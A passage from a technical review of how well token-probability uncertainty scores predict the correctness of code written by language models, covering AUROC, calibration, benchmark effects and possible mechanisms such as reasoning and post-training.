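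Worst-token scores can also become much less predictive in a larger model, as they do in Qwen3. On APPS Introductory, the mean of the five highest token entropies has an AUROC of 0.813 for Qwen3-14B and 0.573 for Qwen3-32B. On APPS Interview, it drops from 0.798 to 0.616. The drop is nearly as large as that for mean entropy on Introductory and slightly larger on Interview. The score is still above chance for the 32B model, but a filter tuned on the 14B model would work much less well there, and the pass rate changes too little to reveal the problem.

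Program length may also partly explain the results for Gemini, because it affects worst-token scores. If Pro's failures are mostly on problems with long solutions, a worst-token score could keep its AUROC even if the token probabilities had become less informative. An AUROC for length alone would settle this, but Bouchard and colleagues don't report one.

### When a strong model leaves few failures

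As a model improves, its signal becomes harder to measure, whether or not the signal changes, because the model fails less often. When failures are rare, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is roughly $1/\sqrt{12\,n_2}$, where $n_2$ is the number of failures. Adding more problems that the model solves barely reduces the standard error.

To detect a drop in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.60 between two strong models, with a gap of two standard errors, researchers would need about 67 failures from each model. At Qwen3-Coder-30B's pass rate on HumanEval, that would take about 1,200 problems, more than seven times as many as the benchmark has. A stronger model would need even more problems because it fails less often.

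He, Sharma and David (2026) ran into this problem with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*. They generate ten programs for a problem, run them all on the same inputs and score uncertainty by how much the programs' behaviour differs, without using token probabilities. On LiveCodeBench as a whole, their better score predicted Opus 4.5's failures with an AUROC of 0.825, close to the 0.844 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Opus 4.5's pass rate was 82.7% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 30.8%.

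On the easy problems alone, the AUROC for Opus 4.5 was 0.482. Four other scores based on multiple samples ranged from 0.423 to 0.483. On the medium and hard problems, He and colleagues' better score had AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.839.

He et al. attribute the low values to the small number of failures. Opus 4.5 solved 95.34% of the easy problems, so the ranking of a few programs could change the AUROC substantially. If about a third of the benchmark's 1,055 problems are easy, there were only about 16 failures, and its standard error is about 0.07. The five low values also aren't independent evidence, because all five scores come from attempts at the same problems with the same few failures.

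However, sampling error may not fully explain Opus 4.5's low AUROC on easy problems. The same score had AUROCs of 0.730 to 0.801 on these problems for the other three models. If its true AUROC for Opus 4.5 were 0.75, the observed 0.482 would be more than three standard errors below that. Opus 4.5's ten programs may instead nearly always behave alike on easy problems, including the ones it gets wrong. The score would then be zero for most working and most failing programs, and these ties would pull the AUROC towards 0.5. This would be a real weakness of the score on easy problems. Deciding between these explanations would require more failures, from a larger set of easy problems or repeated runs.

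The same caution applies to claims that a strong model's token probabilities are useless on an easy benchmark. If the model fails only nine problems, a score with a measured AUROC of 0.50 could still predict correctness as well as most scores in this field.

### Measures that improve with the pass rate

Other common measures can make a score look better as a model improves, even while its ability to rank programs gets worse. Expected calibration error is one. For length-normalised likelihood on Python, Bouchard and colleagues report these values:

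| Model | Pass rate | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 0.253 | 0.761 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0.051 | 0.691 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 0.015 | 0.580 |

Judged by calibration, Pro's likelihood is excellent and Flash-Lite's is poor. Judged by AUROC, the order reverses.

Pro's likelihood scores are probably better calibrated on these problems because Pro solves more of them. A typical token in generated code has a high probability in any of these models, and the figures are consistent with an average likelihood of about 0.92 for all three. As an estimate of the chance of success, 0.92 is far too high for Flash-Lite, which solves only 67% of the problems, but about right for Pro, which solves 91%. On Java and SQL, where Pro solves about half of the problems, its calibration error is 0.435 and 0.521, respectively.

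Pro is well calibrated on Python, but its predictions look accurate almost entirely because 91% of its programs pass. Their Brier score is 0.078, and predicting 91% for every program would give 0.082.

The area under the precision-recall curve has the same problem. It is computed by accepting programs in order of their score and tracking what share of the accepted programs work. A random score has an expected area about equal to the pass rate, so the area rises automatically as a model improves. In *Code Is More Than Text*, mean entropy has an area of 0.957 for Qwen3-Coder-30B on HumanEval, where a random score would get about 0.945. For Qwen3-14B on APPS Interview, the area is 0.414, and a random score would get about 0.286. The improvement over chance is therefore much larger on APPS Interview (about 0.128) than on HumanEval (about 0.012), even though the area is much lower.

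### Older models and raw scores

The limited evidence from old models doesn't show the strong signal one would expect if it had weakened steadily as models improved. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) compared a response's probability with the share of tests it passed on LiveCodeBench, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and CodeGen-6B-mono, an open model from Salesforce.

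On the easy problems, the signal was weaker in the less capable model. The correlation was 0.02 for CodeGen, which passed 14.7% of the tests on average, and 0.17 for the OpenAI model, which passed 47.2%. The OpenAI model's correlation was 0.11 on medium problems and 0.09 on hard ones.

A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60 at a pass rate of 50%, so the signal in GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct may have been similar to the signals in newer models. Some of the reported p-values are also hard to reconcile with the number of problems. For the medium problems, Sharma and David report a p-value of 0.82, but a correlation of 0.11 over 332 problems would normally give a p-value of about 0.045. They may have used fewer problems, or the table may contain an error.

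Their paper also shows why raw log-probabilities from different models are not comparable. For a task that involves counting passengers over 60, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct wrote three correct programs and assigned them log-probabilities from −624 to −582. CodeGen wrote an incorrect program and assigned it a much higher log-probability of −443.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found a similar problem with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The study compared four models to see whether accuracy rose from one model to the next as average confidence rose or average entropy fell. At the step to the smallest model, every such score picked the wrong model as the more accurate one. The paper traces this to a difference in calibration between two families, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. The result shows that a model's average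 confidence can reflect its family more than its accuracy, but the study didn't measure how well the scores separate working programs from failing ones.

A threshold chosen for one model shouldn't carry over to another, because a likelihood of 0.95 may be unusually low for one model and unusually high for the next. AUROC avoids this problem as long as researchers compute it separately for each model.

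### Which models return token probabilities

Researchers can compute these scores for a closed model only if its provider returns the probabilities. Sharma and David chose an older OpenAI model because the company's latest models didn't return them when the paper was written in early 2025. Bouchard and colleagues obtained them for all five of their closed models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so access depends on the model as well as the company.

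Bouchard and colleagues' entropy-based scores and the probability margin also require the probabilities of several alternative tokens at every position. If a provider returned only the emitted token's probability, users could compute likelihood and the lowest token probability, but not these scores. Anyone running an open-weight model can read the full distribution and compute all of them.

Limited access to token probabilities restricts what researchers can learn about the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 has a higher LiveCodeBench pass rate than any other model in these studies except Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, but He and colleagues tested it only with scores that compare samples, so its results can't show whether its token probabilities are informative. The models with token-probability results all date from 2025 or earlier. Much stronger coding models have appeared since, and it would be a guess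 to say that the decline seen in Gemini extends to them. Providers can also add or withdraw access with each release, so a developer who plans to rely on a token-probability score should check that the next model will still return the probabilities it requires.

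## Why might improving a model weaken the signal?

Four mechanisms could weaken the signal as models improve, but the evidence for each in code is limited. Training may fix a model's low-confidence errors and leave the high-confidence ones. Post-training may raise the probability a model assigns to everything it writes, including its mistakes. Reasoning before writing may determine the solution before the first token of code. And a stronger model may be able to write a program correctly in more ways, so its entropy may reflect the number of correct options rather than uncertainty about correctness.

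Rathnasuriya and Yang tested the effect of post-training directly on code, and it didn't clearly weaken the signal in either model. Reasoning is the explanation with the strongest experimental support, but the experiments used questions about images. Studies of question answering support the explanation based on leftover errors, while the one based on free choice is still mostly a hypothesis.

### The errors that remain

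Suppose a model fails 40 problems. It was hesitant in 30 of these failures, and a randomly chosen working program outscores one of them with probability 0.9. It was confident in the other 10, where the probability is only 0.5. The AUROC is the average over all 40 failures:

$$\frac{30 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.5}{40} = 0.80$$

A better model fails only 10 problems, with 2 hesitant failures and 8 confident ones:

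$$\frac{2 \times 0.9 + 8 \times 0.5}{10} = 0.58$$

The score detects each kind of failure as well as before, but the AUROC falls because most of the easily detected failures are gone. If the better model had kept 8 hesitant failures and 2 confident ones, the AUROC would have risen to 0.82, so the argument depends on which failures better models stop making.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. They call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 more answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, all mean the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

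Token probabilities were also worse at detecting self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues tested this on three of the nine models and on Mistral-12B. The table gives the AUROC for each model, averaged over the two sets of questions.

| Model | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.832 | 0.628 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.798 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.700 | 0.520 |
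| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.687 | 0.497 |

The columns average 0.75 and 0.56. If the invented example used these values instead of 0.9 and 0.5, its AUROC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60, a smaller drop but still a large one by the standards of this field.

Some self-consistent "errors" could be right answers that a faulty answer key marks wrong. These would make up a growing share of failures as a model improves, and no score could detect them. But they probably don't explain most of Tan and colleagues' result. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If the answer key were usually at fault, the two models should have agreed more often.

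It is less clear that this happens in code. When a model misreads a specification, it may be confident in the wrong code, and such failures may persist as the model improves. Code models do have some persistent failures. When Rathnasuriya and Yang sampled repeatedly, each additional sample helped less, and some tasks stayed unsolved. But they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their result can't show whether such failures make up a larger share of errors in stronger models.

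One result for the Gemini models is evidence against self-consistent errors as the main cause of their decline on Python. Bouchard and colleagues also tested functional entropy, a score that doesn't use token probabilities. They sampled ten extra programs per problem at a temperature of 1, had a language model group the programs that should behave alike, and computed the entropy over the groups. If a model makes the same mistake every time, all its programs go into one group and the entropy is zero, as it is when every program is right. Tan and colleagues found that a similar score for question answering had AUROCs of only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

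If Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures were mostly of this kind, functional entropy would have done badly too. But its AUROC was 0.829 for Pro and 0.857 for Flash-Lite, a far smaller drop than for likelihood. So when Pro failed, its other attempts often behaved differently. Extra samples alone don't explain why functional entropy did well, because averaging the likelihoods of Pro's eleven programs gave an AUROC of only 0.594.

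This doesn't rule out another version of the argument, in which Pro writes different programs on different attempts but gives nearly all the tokens in each one a high probability. Its remaining failures would then be confident, as measured by average likelihood, but not self-consistent.

### Post-training makes models more certain

Instruction tuning trains a base model further on examples of requests and good responses. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder on MBPP+. In OpenCoder's failing programs, instruction tuning raised the average token probability from 0.8685 to 0.9224 and cut the average entropy from 0.475 to 0.240. Its passing programs shifted by a similar amount. DeepSeek-Coder also became more certain in its failing programs.

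| Model | Score | AUROC, base | AUROC, instruction-tuned | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder | Average token probability | 0.523 | 0.509 | −0.014 (−0.091 to 0.065) |
| | Average entropy | 0.492 | 0.524 | +0.032 (−0.047 to 0.114) |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Average token probability | 0.439 | 0.565 | +0.126 (0.045 to 0.209) |
| | Average entropy | 0.442 | 0.567 | +0.126 (0.044 to 0.208) |

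OpenCoder's results show no clear change. The signal improved for DeepSeek-Coder. The base model tended to be more certain about its failing programs than about its working ones, while the tuned model was slightly more certain about its working ones. A model can therefore become more confident in its mistakes while its scores get better at ranking programs.

However, the experiment was poorly suited to detecting a loss because neither base version had a useful signal to lose. AUROC was already near chance for OpenCoder's base version and below chance for DeepSeek-Coder's. The base and tuned versions also wrote different programs, so the changes in AUROC may partly reflect which problems each version failed.

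A simple model of sharpening shows why more certainty could either help or hurt. Zenn and Geiping analyse a distribution that raises the probability of every complete output to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{Z_\alpha(x)}$$

Here $Z_\alpha(x)$ is the sum of $p(y \mid x)^\alpha$ over all possible outputs. Taking logarithms gives

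$$\log p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \alpha \log p(y \mid x) - \log Z_\alpha(x)$$

For programs that solve the same problem, $Z_\alpha(x)$ is the same, so sharpening doesn't change their order when ranked by summed log-probability. Across problems, $Z_\alpha(x)$ can differ, so the order can change. Suppose a model gives program A a probability of 0.5 on one problem and a single alternative the other 0.5. On another problem, it gives program B a probability of 0.4 and sixty alternatives 0.01 each. A ranks higher before sharpening. With $\alpha = 2$, A stays at 0.5 but B rises to 0.96, so B ranks higher. This improves the ranking if only B is correct and worsens it if only A is correct.

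Sharpening doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate either. Zenn and Geiping show that accuracy rises with $\alpha$ only if correct answers to a prompt tend to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. In their tests on HumanEval, the correlations between log-probability and correctness among answers to the same prompt centred on zero. Sharpening alone should therefore make a model more certain about these problems without making it solve many more of them. Real post-training also enables a model to solve problems it used to fail.

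Reinforcement learning for code usually rewards programs that pass tests. The average reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on passing programs, and if several programs pass, the model can always write the same one without lowering its reward. Nothing in this objective keeps entropy high unless the designers add a term to preserve variety. The reward also doesn't depend on how confident the model was in a program that failed.

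Reinforcement learning might also change which failures remain. In one common method, the algorithm generates several programs for a problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If all of them fail, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. In groups of eight, a problem the model solves in half its attempts produces both passing and failing programs 99% of the time, compared with 8% for a problem it solves in 1% of its attempts.

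Training would then improve the model much faster on problems it sometimes solves than on those it almost never solves, which could produce the shift in the 40-failure example. But this argument is based on how the algorithm works, and it is incomplete because a model can fail a problem nearly every time in many different ways, with low token probabilities in each failing program.

Zenn and Geiping found more consistently positive correlations in post-trained models than in base models, which is evidence against the signal weakening. But the difference came mostly from IFEval, where the post-trained models had small positive correlations instead of negative ones, so it provides little evidence about code. They also gave the post-trained models their usual chat format and the base models the plain prompt, so training wasn't the only difference between the two groups.

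### Reasoning before the code

*Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) describes models that reason before they write code. The model may break down the task, consider special cases or outline the solution, and this commits it to choices in advance. The probabilities of the code tokens then depend on the reasoning as well as the prompt.

*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a question from the uncertainty that remains after the model has followed a particular line of reasoning. Suppose a model chooses a correct plan 60% of the time and a faulty one the other 40%. Whichever plan it chooses, it then writes the code with an average token probability of 0.99. The working and failing programs have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The model was uncertain only at the tokens where it chose the plan, and a score computed from the code alone omits those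 tokens.

An experiment in *Code Is More Than Text* suggests that choosing a plan can be the hardest part of writing correct code. Qwen3-14B solved 54% of MBPP problems from the usual prompt, but 98% when the prompt also included correct pseudo-code, a step-by-step outline of the solution. The pseudo-code may also have supplied details missing from the problem statement, so better planning may not explain the whole gain.

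In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested how reasoning affects models that answer questions about images. They compared Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct answering directly, the same model prompted to reason first, and a version trained to reason. They computed the scores from the answer tokens only.

Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much the error rate falls as the least certain answers are rejected. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one, and negative for one that is worse than random. The table gives the ratio for perplexity and the accuracy of both the direct answers and the version trained to reason.

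| Benchmark | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, trained to reason | Ratio, direct | Ratio, prompted to reason | Ratio, trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (pet breeds) | 79.3% | 77.2% | 0.711 | 0.211 | 0.089 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 55.9% | 56.0% | 0.498 | 0.176 | 0.071 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert questions) | 38.1% | 56.6% | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| MathVista (visual maths) | 63.6% | 80.3% | 0.406 | 0.178 | −0.050 |

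Reasoning lowered the ratio on every benchmark. On MathVista, the version trained to reason was much more accurate, but its perplexity no longer helped to identify its errors. On the pet breeds and OK-VQA benchmarks, the ratio fell sharply even though accuracy hardly changed, so a drop in errors can't explain the result there.

Welch and colleagues think the cause is that the reasoning already contains the answer. In one example, the right answer is 2 inches. The model answers 3 both with and without reasoning, but its confidence rises sharply as the reasoning converges on 3. Across the benchmarks, the model gave its final answer a higher probability when the reasoning mentioned that answer more often, even if the answer was wrong. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this, because it went with lower confidence.

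To test this explanation, they took 3,900 OK-VQA answers that also appeared in the reasoning, masked every mention of the answer there, and recomputed the answer's probability. The ratio for the probability of the whole answer rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The answers didn't change, so the gain must have come from the scores. The pattern was less clear on MathVista, where masking random tokens made the ranking much worse, perhaps because it damaged the steps of the calculation.

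It is unclear how far this carries over to code, because the answers in these tests are short and the reasoning often states them word for word. A model's reasoning might contain a complete draft of a program, which the final code would mostly copy, or only a rough plan, in which case the code tokens would still reflect uncertainty about the details.

Reasoning might explain part of the decline in the Gemini models. According to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, Gemini 2.5 Pro always reasons, Flash reasons by default but users can turn it off, and Flash-Lite reasons only if users turn it on. With the default settings, Pro and Flash, the two models with the weaker signal on Python, would be the two that reason. They also have the lowest likelihood AUROCs on SQL, where GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which don't have a reasoning mode, do about as well as Flash-Lite.

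Bouchard and colleagues don't report which settings they used, and their cost figures make it unclear whether Flash was reasoning. An average Java answer from Flash cost $0.00047, which pays for at most 188 output tokens at the price they give, $2.50 per million. Google charges for reasoning tokens as output, so either Flash did little or no reasoning on these problems, or the researchers left the reasoning tokens out of the cost. If Flash wasn't reasoning, then reasoning can't explain its low AUROC on Java.

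Pro's results also suggest that its reasoning settled most of the program but left a few uncertain choices. Averaging over all the tokens would hide those choices, but the lowest token probability could still reflect them. On Python, that score predicted correctness almost as well for Pro as for Flash-Lite. If the reasoning had settled every detail, the score should have become less informative, unless it was mostly detecting long programs.

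Users can turn Flash's reasoning off, so researchers could test this directly by running the model on the same problems in both modes and comparing the AUROCs of the code tokens. Zenn and Geiping came close to such a test when they turned on Qwen3's reasoning in an additional experiment. Accuracy on HumanEval mostly improved, but the models often reached the limit of 3,072 tokens before finishing. Zenn and Geiping report accuracy and length for these runs, but not the correlation between log-probability and correctness.

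If the model's uncertainty now shows up in the reasoning tokens instead of the code tokens, scores computed on the reasoning might recover the signal. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) divided reasoning text into segments and compared the average token entropy of valid and invalid ones. Entropy was significantly higher in the invalid segments. It rose around the point where the reasoning first went wrong and stayed higher in the invalid segments that followed. This suggests looking for a signal in the reasoning, though it doesn't show that entropy there predicts whether a finished program works.

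Users of Gemini can't easily look there, because Google returns only a summary of the reasoning, so a test would need open-weight models.

### More correct ways to write a program

Free choices can involve whole programs as well as variable names. *Code Is More Than Text* points out that two correct versions of quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, can look entirely different. If stronger models can produce a wider range of correct programs, a larger share of their entropy may come from such choices.

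The entropy of a model's distribution over whole programs splits exactly into two parts, because a program's text determines its behaviour:

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{behaviour}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{behaviour})$$

A model's entropy over the programs it might write is its uncertainty about what the program will do plus its average uncertainty about how to write a program that does it. Suppose a weak model writes one correct program 60% of the time and one faulty program 40% of the time. Its entropy is 0.67 nats, all of it uncertainty about behaviour. A strong model writes a correct program 95% of the time, in eight equally probable versions, and a single faulty program 5% of the time. Its uncertainty about behaviour is 0.20 nats, but its choice of version adds 1.98 nats. The strong model therefore has more than three times as much entropy, although it is far more likely to be right.

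The signal weakens when the number of different programs a model is likely to write varies from problem to problem. A model may write many correct solutions to a familiar problem but repeat a single wrong approach to an unfamiliar one. Its entropy would then be higher on the problem it solves. An overall rise in entropy wouldn't lower the AUROC, since AUROC compares programs from the same model.

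Evidence from *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) fits the idea that many uncertain tokens don't matter for correctness. The study trained classifiers to predict correctness from a model's internal activations. Those that used only the activations at high-entropy tokens did no better than the best classifier that used a single token position. The study concludes that high entropy alone isn't enough to identify the positions that decide whether a program is correct. But it doesn't show that free choice accounts for more of the entropy in stronger models.

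The functional entropy results for Gemini also fit this explanation, because grouping programs by behaviour removes most of the uncertainty about wording. On Python, the AUROC of functional entropy was higher than that of average token entropy by 0.083 for Flash-Lite and 0.247 for Pro. But reasoning could produce the same pattern, because if Pro chooses a different plan on each attempt, its programs will behave differently even when token entropy is low within each one.

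Post-training may also work against this mechanism. OpenCoder's entropy fell by about half after instruction tuning, for both passing and failing programs, which could mean that the tuned model writes each program in fewer ways. A stronger model might be able to write more correct versions and still nearly always write the same one. Researchers could test this by sampling many programs per problem from weaker and stronger models, keeping only those that pass, and measuring how much their text varies.

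## Why do some models and benchmarks give results at or below chance?

Some token-probability scores predict correctness no better than chance, and others do worse because they tend to rate wrong code above correct code. The clearest reversals come from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that use many libraries, and from CodeNet, where models translate programs between languages. Unusual outputs could explain the BigCodeBench result, and how the researchers labelled the problems could explain the CodeNet result, so neither shows that models are generally more certain about wrong code.

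### No signal or a reversed one

A score with an AUROC of 0.5 does not help rank programs, but one with an AUROC of 0.3 can be reversed to give a useful 0.7.

Reversing the score helps only if the signal is consistently backwards. CodeLlama's perplexity has an AUROC of 0.670 on HumanEval+, but on BigCodeBench its failing programs tend to have lower perplexity than its passing ones. A developer who reversed the score because of BigCodeBench would get an AUROC of 0.330 on HumanEval+. Developers therefore need to choose the direction using labelled programs of the same kind, written by the same model.

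Sampling error can also push an AUROC below 0.5 when a model has few failures, as on HumanEval. It is less likely to explain the AUROC of 0.450 for Qwen3-32B's mean entropy on APPS Introductory, which is 2.7 standard errors below 0.5.

Some papers hide reversals. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* tests whether uncertainty early in generation predicts failure, and reports every AUROC on a scale from 0.5 to 1, on the grounds that negating the score corrects a lower value. This also makes useless scores look slightly useful. DeepSeek-Coder passed 7.4% of the study's 298 BigCodeBench tasks in one attempt. With one program per task, a score with no signal would have a standard error of about 0.064, and its folded AUROC would average 0.55. The study's reported AUROCs are roughly 0.55 to 0.60. (More programs per task would reduce this bias.)

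### The reversal on BigCodeBench

On BigCodeBench, Rathnasuriya and Yang found that CodeLlama's average token probability was 0.956 in failing programs and 0.943 in passing ones. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the averages were 0.920 and 0.897. The gaps are larger among the least certain tenth of tokens:

| Model | Passing: mean | Passing: median | Passing: standard deviation | Failing: mean | Failing: median | Failing: standard deviation |
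|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.602 | 0.585 | 0.094 | 0.730 | 0.668 | 0.204 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.455 | 0.434 | 0.122 | 0.574 | 0.516 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.511 | 0.507 | 0.080 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.079 |
| OpenCoder | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.099 | 0.577 | 0.572 | 0.095 |

For CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, all the gaps are significant (p < 0.001). Their failing programs also vary about twice as much as their passing ones, which doesn't happen with the other two models. This suggests that the failing programs include a separate group with extremely high confidence.

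Such a group could produce the whole reversal. Suppose 65% of CodeLlama's failing programs have the same spread of scores as its passing ones, while the other 35% score about 0.97. If the ordinary scores follow a bell curve, the failing programs would have a mean of 0.73, a median of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.19, all close to the reported values. The score would not distinguish passing from failing programs outside the extra group, but that group would lower CodeLlama's AUROC to about 0.33. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a group of 23% gives a similarly good match to the reported values. Other mixtures might fit as well, so this is only a plausible reconstruction.

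Rathnasuriya and Yang's filtering experiment also suggests that the most confident programs are part of the reason. When they kept only the 10% of each model's programs with the highest average confidence, none of those from CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder passed. For CodeLlama, none of the top 25% passed either, whereas a random quarter of its programs would contain about 19 of the 75 that passed.

Repetitive output is one likely source of such confidence. Suppose a program has 90 tokens with probability 0.98 and 10 with probability 0.60, so the least certain tenth averages 0.60. The model then repeats itself for another 900 tokens at 0.999. The least certain tenth now covers 100 tokens and averages 0.94, although the original code hasn't changed. Kang and colleagues found that perplexity favoured repetitive responses on maths problems, so the effect occurs at least outside code.

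Short or truncated outputs are less obvious explanations. Being short doesn't by itself raise an output's average token probability, but a short answer that mostly copies the function header from the prompt would have high token probabilities. Truncation makes a program fail without making its tokens more probable, but a model stuck in a loop often stops only at the length limit, so truncation and repetition may occur together.

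Rathnasuriya and Yang describe the result as a systematic mismatch in which the models are most confident when they are wrong. The failing outputs did have higher token probabilities, but we can't tell from their data whether this holds for complete, ordinary programs, because the paper doesn't break down the failures by length, repetition or whether the model finished. It does mention that token filtering and truncation could affect the scores.

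The pass rates give another reason to inspect the outputs. The table compares them with those in the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024).

| Model | Source | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Rathnasuriya and Yang | 34.1% | 46.0% | 6.5% |
| | *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* | 33.5% | 44.4% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (about 7B) | Rathnasuriya and Yang | 70.1% | 66.1% | 20.6% |
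| | *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* | 71.3% | 65.6% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Rathnasuriya and Yang | 71.3% | 65.9% | 8.2% |
| | *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* | 84.1% | 71.7% | 41.0% |

CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder get almost the same results in both sources on the two easier benchmarks, but all three models do much worse in Rathnasuriya and Yang's BigCodeBench runs. The two models with reversed scores lose the largest share of their expected passes. The studies may have used different prompts, library versions or ways of extracting code from the response. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* reports an even lower 7.4% for DeepSeek-Coder, so the setup matters a lot on this benchmark.

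If Qwen2.5-Coder could really solve 41% of the tasks, it would have lost about 370 passing programs because of the setup. But losing them at random would only move the AUROC towards 0.5. The AUROC would fall below 0.5 only if the lost programs had higher confidence scores than those that still passed.

Researchers could settle much of this by removing outputs that repeat themselves, don't parse or reach the length limit, and recomputing the AUROC. If it rose to 0.5 or above, a simple filter for broken outputs would be more useful than reversing the confidence score.

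### Language and familiarity

Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC on SQL is 0.529, which is near chance, and a shortage of failures doesn't explain it. Bouchard and colleagues suggest constrained syntax as the reason, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini gets 0.678 on the same problems, a gap of 2.7 standard errors.

High probabilities also don't lower the AUROC by themselves, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Fixed syntax distorts that order when its share of the text varies. Suppose two queries each contain one token at 0.5 and are otherwise certain. If one has 20 tokens and the other has 60, their mean NLLs are 0.035 and 0.012. The longer query looks three times as certain because it has more predictable tokens.

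Bad labels are unlikely to explain Pro's result. Functional entropy, which compares the behaviour of several generated queries, has an AUROC of 0.745 for Pro on the same benchmark. If the labels were mostly wrong, its AUROC should also have been at or below chance.

Token probabilities also reflect how familiar a language is. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) asked two models to write seven common operations for graphics processors in several languages, including the widely used CUDA and the much rarer TVM IR, a representation used by a machine-learning compiler. The prompts differed only in the language requested.

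| Model | Mean token entropy, CUDA | Mean token entropy, TVM IR |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.058 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.101 | 0.160 |

Entropy was higher in TVM IR for both models on all seven operations. Redko and colleagues think unfamiliarity is the likely reason, and TVM code is rarer than CUDA code in a large public collection. But they note that the experiment doesn't identify the cause of the difference.

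Higher entropy in a language need not mean more errors. In a separate experiment, Redko and colleagues tested first attempts at optimising code in four settings. Qwen3-Coder-Next got 47% to 69% right in TVM IR, but only 2% to 24% in CUDA. The TVM task was easier in that the model started from a working TVM program and received help with the syntax, whereas for CUDA it had to translate from another framework. If entropy was higher in TVM IR, as in the first experiment, pooling the two languages would tend to give an AUROC below 0.5, because entropy would mainly distinguish the languages and the less familiar one, TVM IR, had more correct programs.

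Familiarity can also mislead a model within one language. In *Code-MUE*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe a HumanEval problem that asks for the even digits between two integers. DeepSeek-Coder kept returning even integers, including multi-digit numbers such as 10 and 12. All 100 of its attempts failed, and they behaved almost identically. Ren and colleagues suggest that programs listing even integers are much more common in the training data. They measured agreement between programs here, not token probability, but a familiar solution to the wrong problem could plausibly score well on both.

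### Below chance on CodeNet

*Code-MUE* estimates uncertainty by running many generated programs and comparing their behaviour. One of its baselines uses token probabilities. Ren and colleagues compute each program's mean NLL, then average it over 100 programs per task. The table shows results for the seven models that returned probabilities. A useful score should have a negative Spearman correlation, since higher uncertainty should go with fewer correct programs.

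| Benchmark | Task | Spearman correlation | AUROC | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNet | Translating programs | −0.019 to 0.091 | 0.331–0.468 | 0.406 |
| HumanEval | Completing functions | −0.024 to 0.094 | 0.447–0.621 | 0.517 |
| MBPP | Writing programs | −0.031 to 0.096 | 0.418–0.604 | 0.507 |
| QuixBugs | Fixing bugs | −0.028 to 0.104 | 0.407–0.587 | 0.498 |

Only CodeNet has AUROCs below 0.5 for every model. A simple sign error is unlikely to be the cause. The main *Code-MUE* score has strongly negative correlations and AUROCs of 0.657 to 0.906 on the same tasks, so if the researchers treated all the scores alike, values above 0.5 mean that uncertainty predicts failure.

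However, the two columns of results define success differently. For the AUROC, a task counts as solved if at least one of the 100 programs passes. For the Spearman correlation, Ren and colleagues probably used the share of the 100 programs that passed. The paper describes this variable as a yes-or-no result for one program, but that can't be right, because Spearman's coefficient can't go beyond about 0.87 in either direction when one variable has only two values, and the paper reports correlations as strong as −0.987.

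If a task counts as solved when at least one of 100 programs passes, tasks on which the model is more uncertain can be more likely to count as solved. Suppose a model writes the same wrong program 100 times for one task. For another, it writes 100 varied programs that each have a 3% chance of passing. The second task has a 95% chance of counting as solved, although nearly all its programs fail. The model is more uncertain about the solved task, which lowers the AUROC.

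For another baseline, the direction of the result depends on how the researchers define success. This baseline measures how much the text of the generated programs varies. On CodeNet, its Spearman correlation has the expected negative sign for all eight models in the study, but its AUROC is below 0.5 for all of them.

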